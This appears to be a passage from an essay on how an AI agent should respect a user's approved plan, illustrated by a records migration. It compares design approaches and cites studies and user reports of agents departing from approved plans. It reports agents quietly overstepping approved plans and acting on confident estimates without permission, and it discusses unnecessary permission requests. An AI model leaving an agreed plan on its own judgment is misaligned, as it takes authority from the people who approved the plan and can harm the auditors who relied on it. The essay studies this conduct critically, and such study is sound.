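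An emergency makes the filter harder to defend. If someone breaks into the old system while the manager is asleep, the AI should stop running it without waiting for her to wake up. It could disconnect the system, keep the records intact and leave her a message. This departs from the plan, but she can reconnect the system in the morning, whereas she couldn't undo a deletion. Any such exception gives the AI some authority to act against the plan, so it is better if the manager agrees to it in advance.

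Other people can also use a record of who decided what. *Acting with AI* (2026) uses Bratman's theory to address legal liability when a person and an AI cause harm together. It argues that courts should look at the plan the two were working from instead of trying to look inside the user's mind or the neural network. If the AI skips the two weeks and the auditors lose access to the records, the approved plan is evidence that the manager didn't authorize this.

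### What each design keeps

An adopted plan has steps, leaves some choices open, and can be revised on certain grounds by someone with the authority to do so.

| Part of the plan | AI that estimates the reward | AI rewarded for adherence | AI that uses the plan as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Only as evidence of what she wants | Kept | Kept |
| Partiality | Lost, because settled and open questions get the same treatment | Kept, but the AI has no reason to fill the gaps well | Kept, and the AI fills the gaps by her preferences |
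| Grounds for revision | Kept, if the reward includes them | Lost | Kept as reasons to consult her |
| Authority to revise | Passes to the AI when it is confident enough | Hers, but the AI may try to influence how she uses it | Hers, apart from agreed exceptions |

The filter keeps the most, but the AI still needs estimated preferences to fill gaps in the plan and to notice when an alternative is worth mentioning. It may also need them to work out what the plan is. If the manager wrote "copy the records on Saturday", she may have chosen Saturday because the offices are empty, or only because it was the first day she thought of. In the second case, she would be annoyed if the AI woke her to ask about copying them on Sunday.

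It seems reasonable for the AI to estimate the manager's preferences but not to treat a high estimate as permission. She usually can't check the estimates, and the AI is most likely to act without her when it is most confident, whether or not it is right. Someone who trusts the estimates completely will see this restraint as a waste.

### How current systems treat decisions and plans

An AI can respect a person's decision only if it can recognize that the person has made one. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 papers, published between 2016 and 2026, on interactive AI systems for writing, coding and design. Almost none of the systems distinguished what a user merely wanted, which the system could weigh against other considerations, from what the user had settled on, which it should carry out. They acted on whatever the user told them, so they would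 have treated "it would be nice to finish by Friday" the same as "we'll run both systems for two weeks".

Ram and colleagues worked from published descriptions, and after an initial sample of 50 papers, only one of the two coders read each paper. But the pattern is so strong that coding errors are unlikely to explain it. The result covers research systems, whereas some commercial coding agents ask users to approve a plan before starting work. Ram and colleagues suggest that systems should also respond to how firmly a user has settled on something, for example by previewing a tentative idea and carrying out a firm one. They distinguish the user's commitment from the system's own confidence, since a system may be confident about what a user has in mind when she is only trying out the idea.

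Some users report that agents depart from plans they have approved. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, mostly from communities about coding agents, and found 6,623 reports of an agent handling a task in a way the user didn't expect. In 11.5% of these, the agent had left the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. One user complained that the agent "quietly does something else" after they approve a plan. Only 0.5% described the opposite problem, an agent failing to adapt when circumstances changed.

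The reports don't establish that agents leave plans twenty times as often as they cling to them, because people post about what they notice and find annoying. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the problems those users had met most often weren't the ones that appeared most often on Reddit. The reports also don't show why an agent departed from its plan. It may have calculated that another course was better, but it may just as well have lost track of the plan. The broader group of failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of reports over the period. This fits the view that models are getting better at following instructions, but other complaints could also have grown faster.

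Users in the survey rated unnecessary requests for permission 1.9 out of 5 for seriousness, among the lowest of the 23 problems. They considered acting on something consequential without asking both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each problem, but the results suggest that users would rather answer a few unnecessary questions than discover later that the agent should have asked.

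In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models and eight variations of the plan. A standard plan helped the agent solve more problems, and reminding it of the plan at intervals reduced plan violations and could improve the results. But a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. The experiment had no user who could revise the plan, so the agent could not report a bad plan to anyone.

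Approval may also mean less than it seems to, because an AI often helps write the plan. Ram and colleagues found that systems seldom record which parts of a joint intention came from the user and which from the system, and they warn that users may come to believe a system's suggestion was their own idea. If the AI proposed the two-week overlap and the manager approved the plan without reading that far, she may have no reason for the overlap that the AI could infer, and may not have made a decision that the AI should respect. She would still want the AI to tell her before dropping the overlap, since she may have read the plan later and promised the auditors those two weeks.
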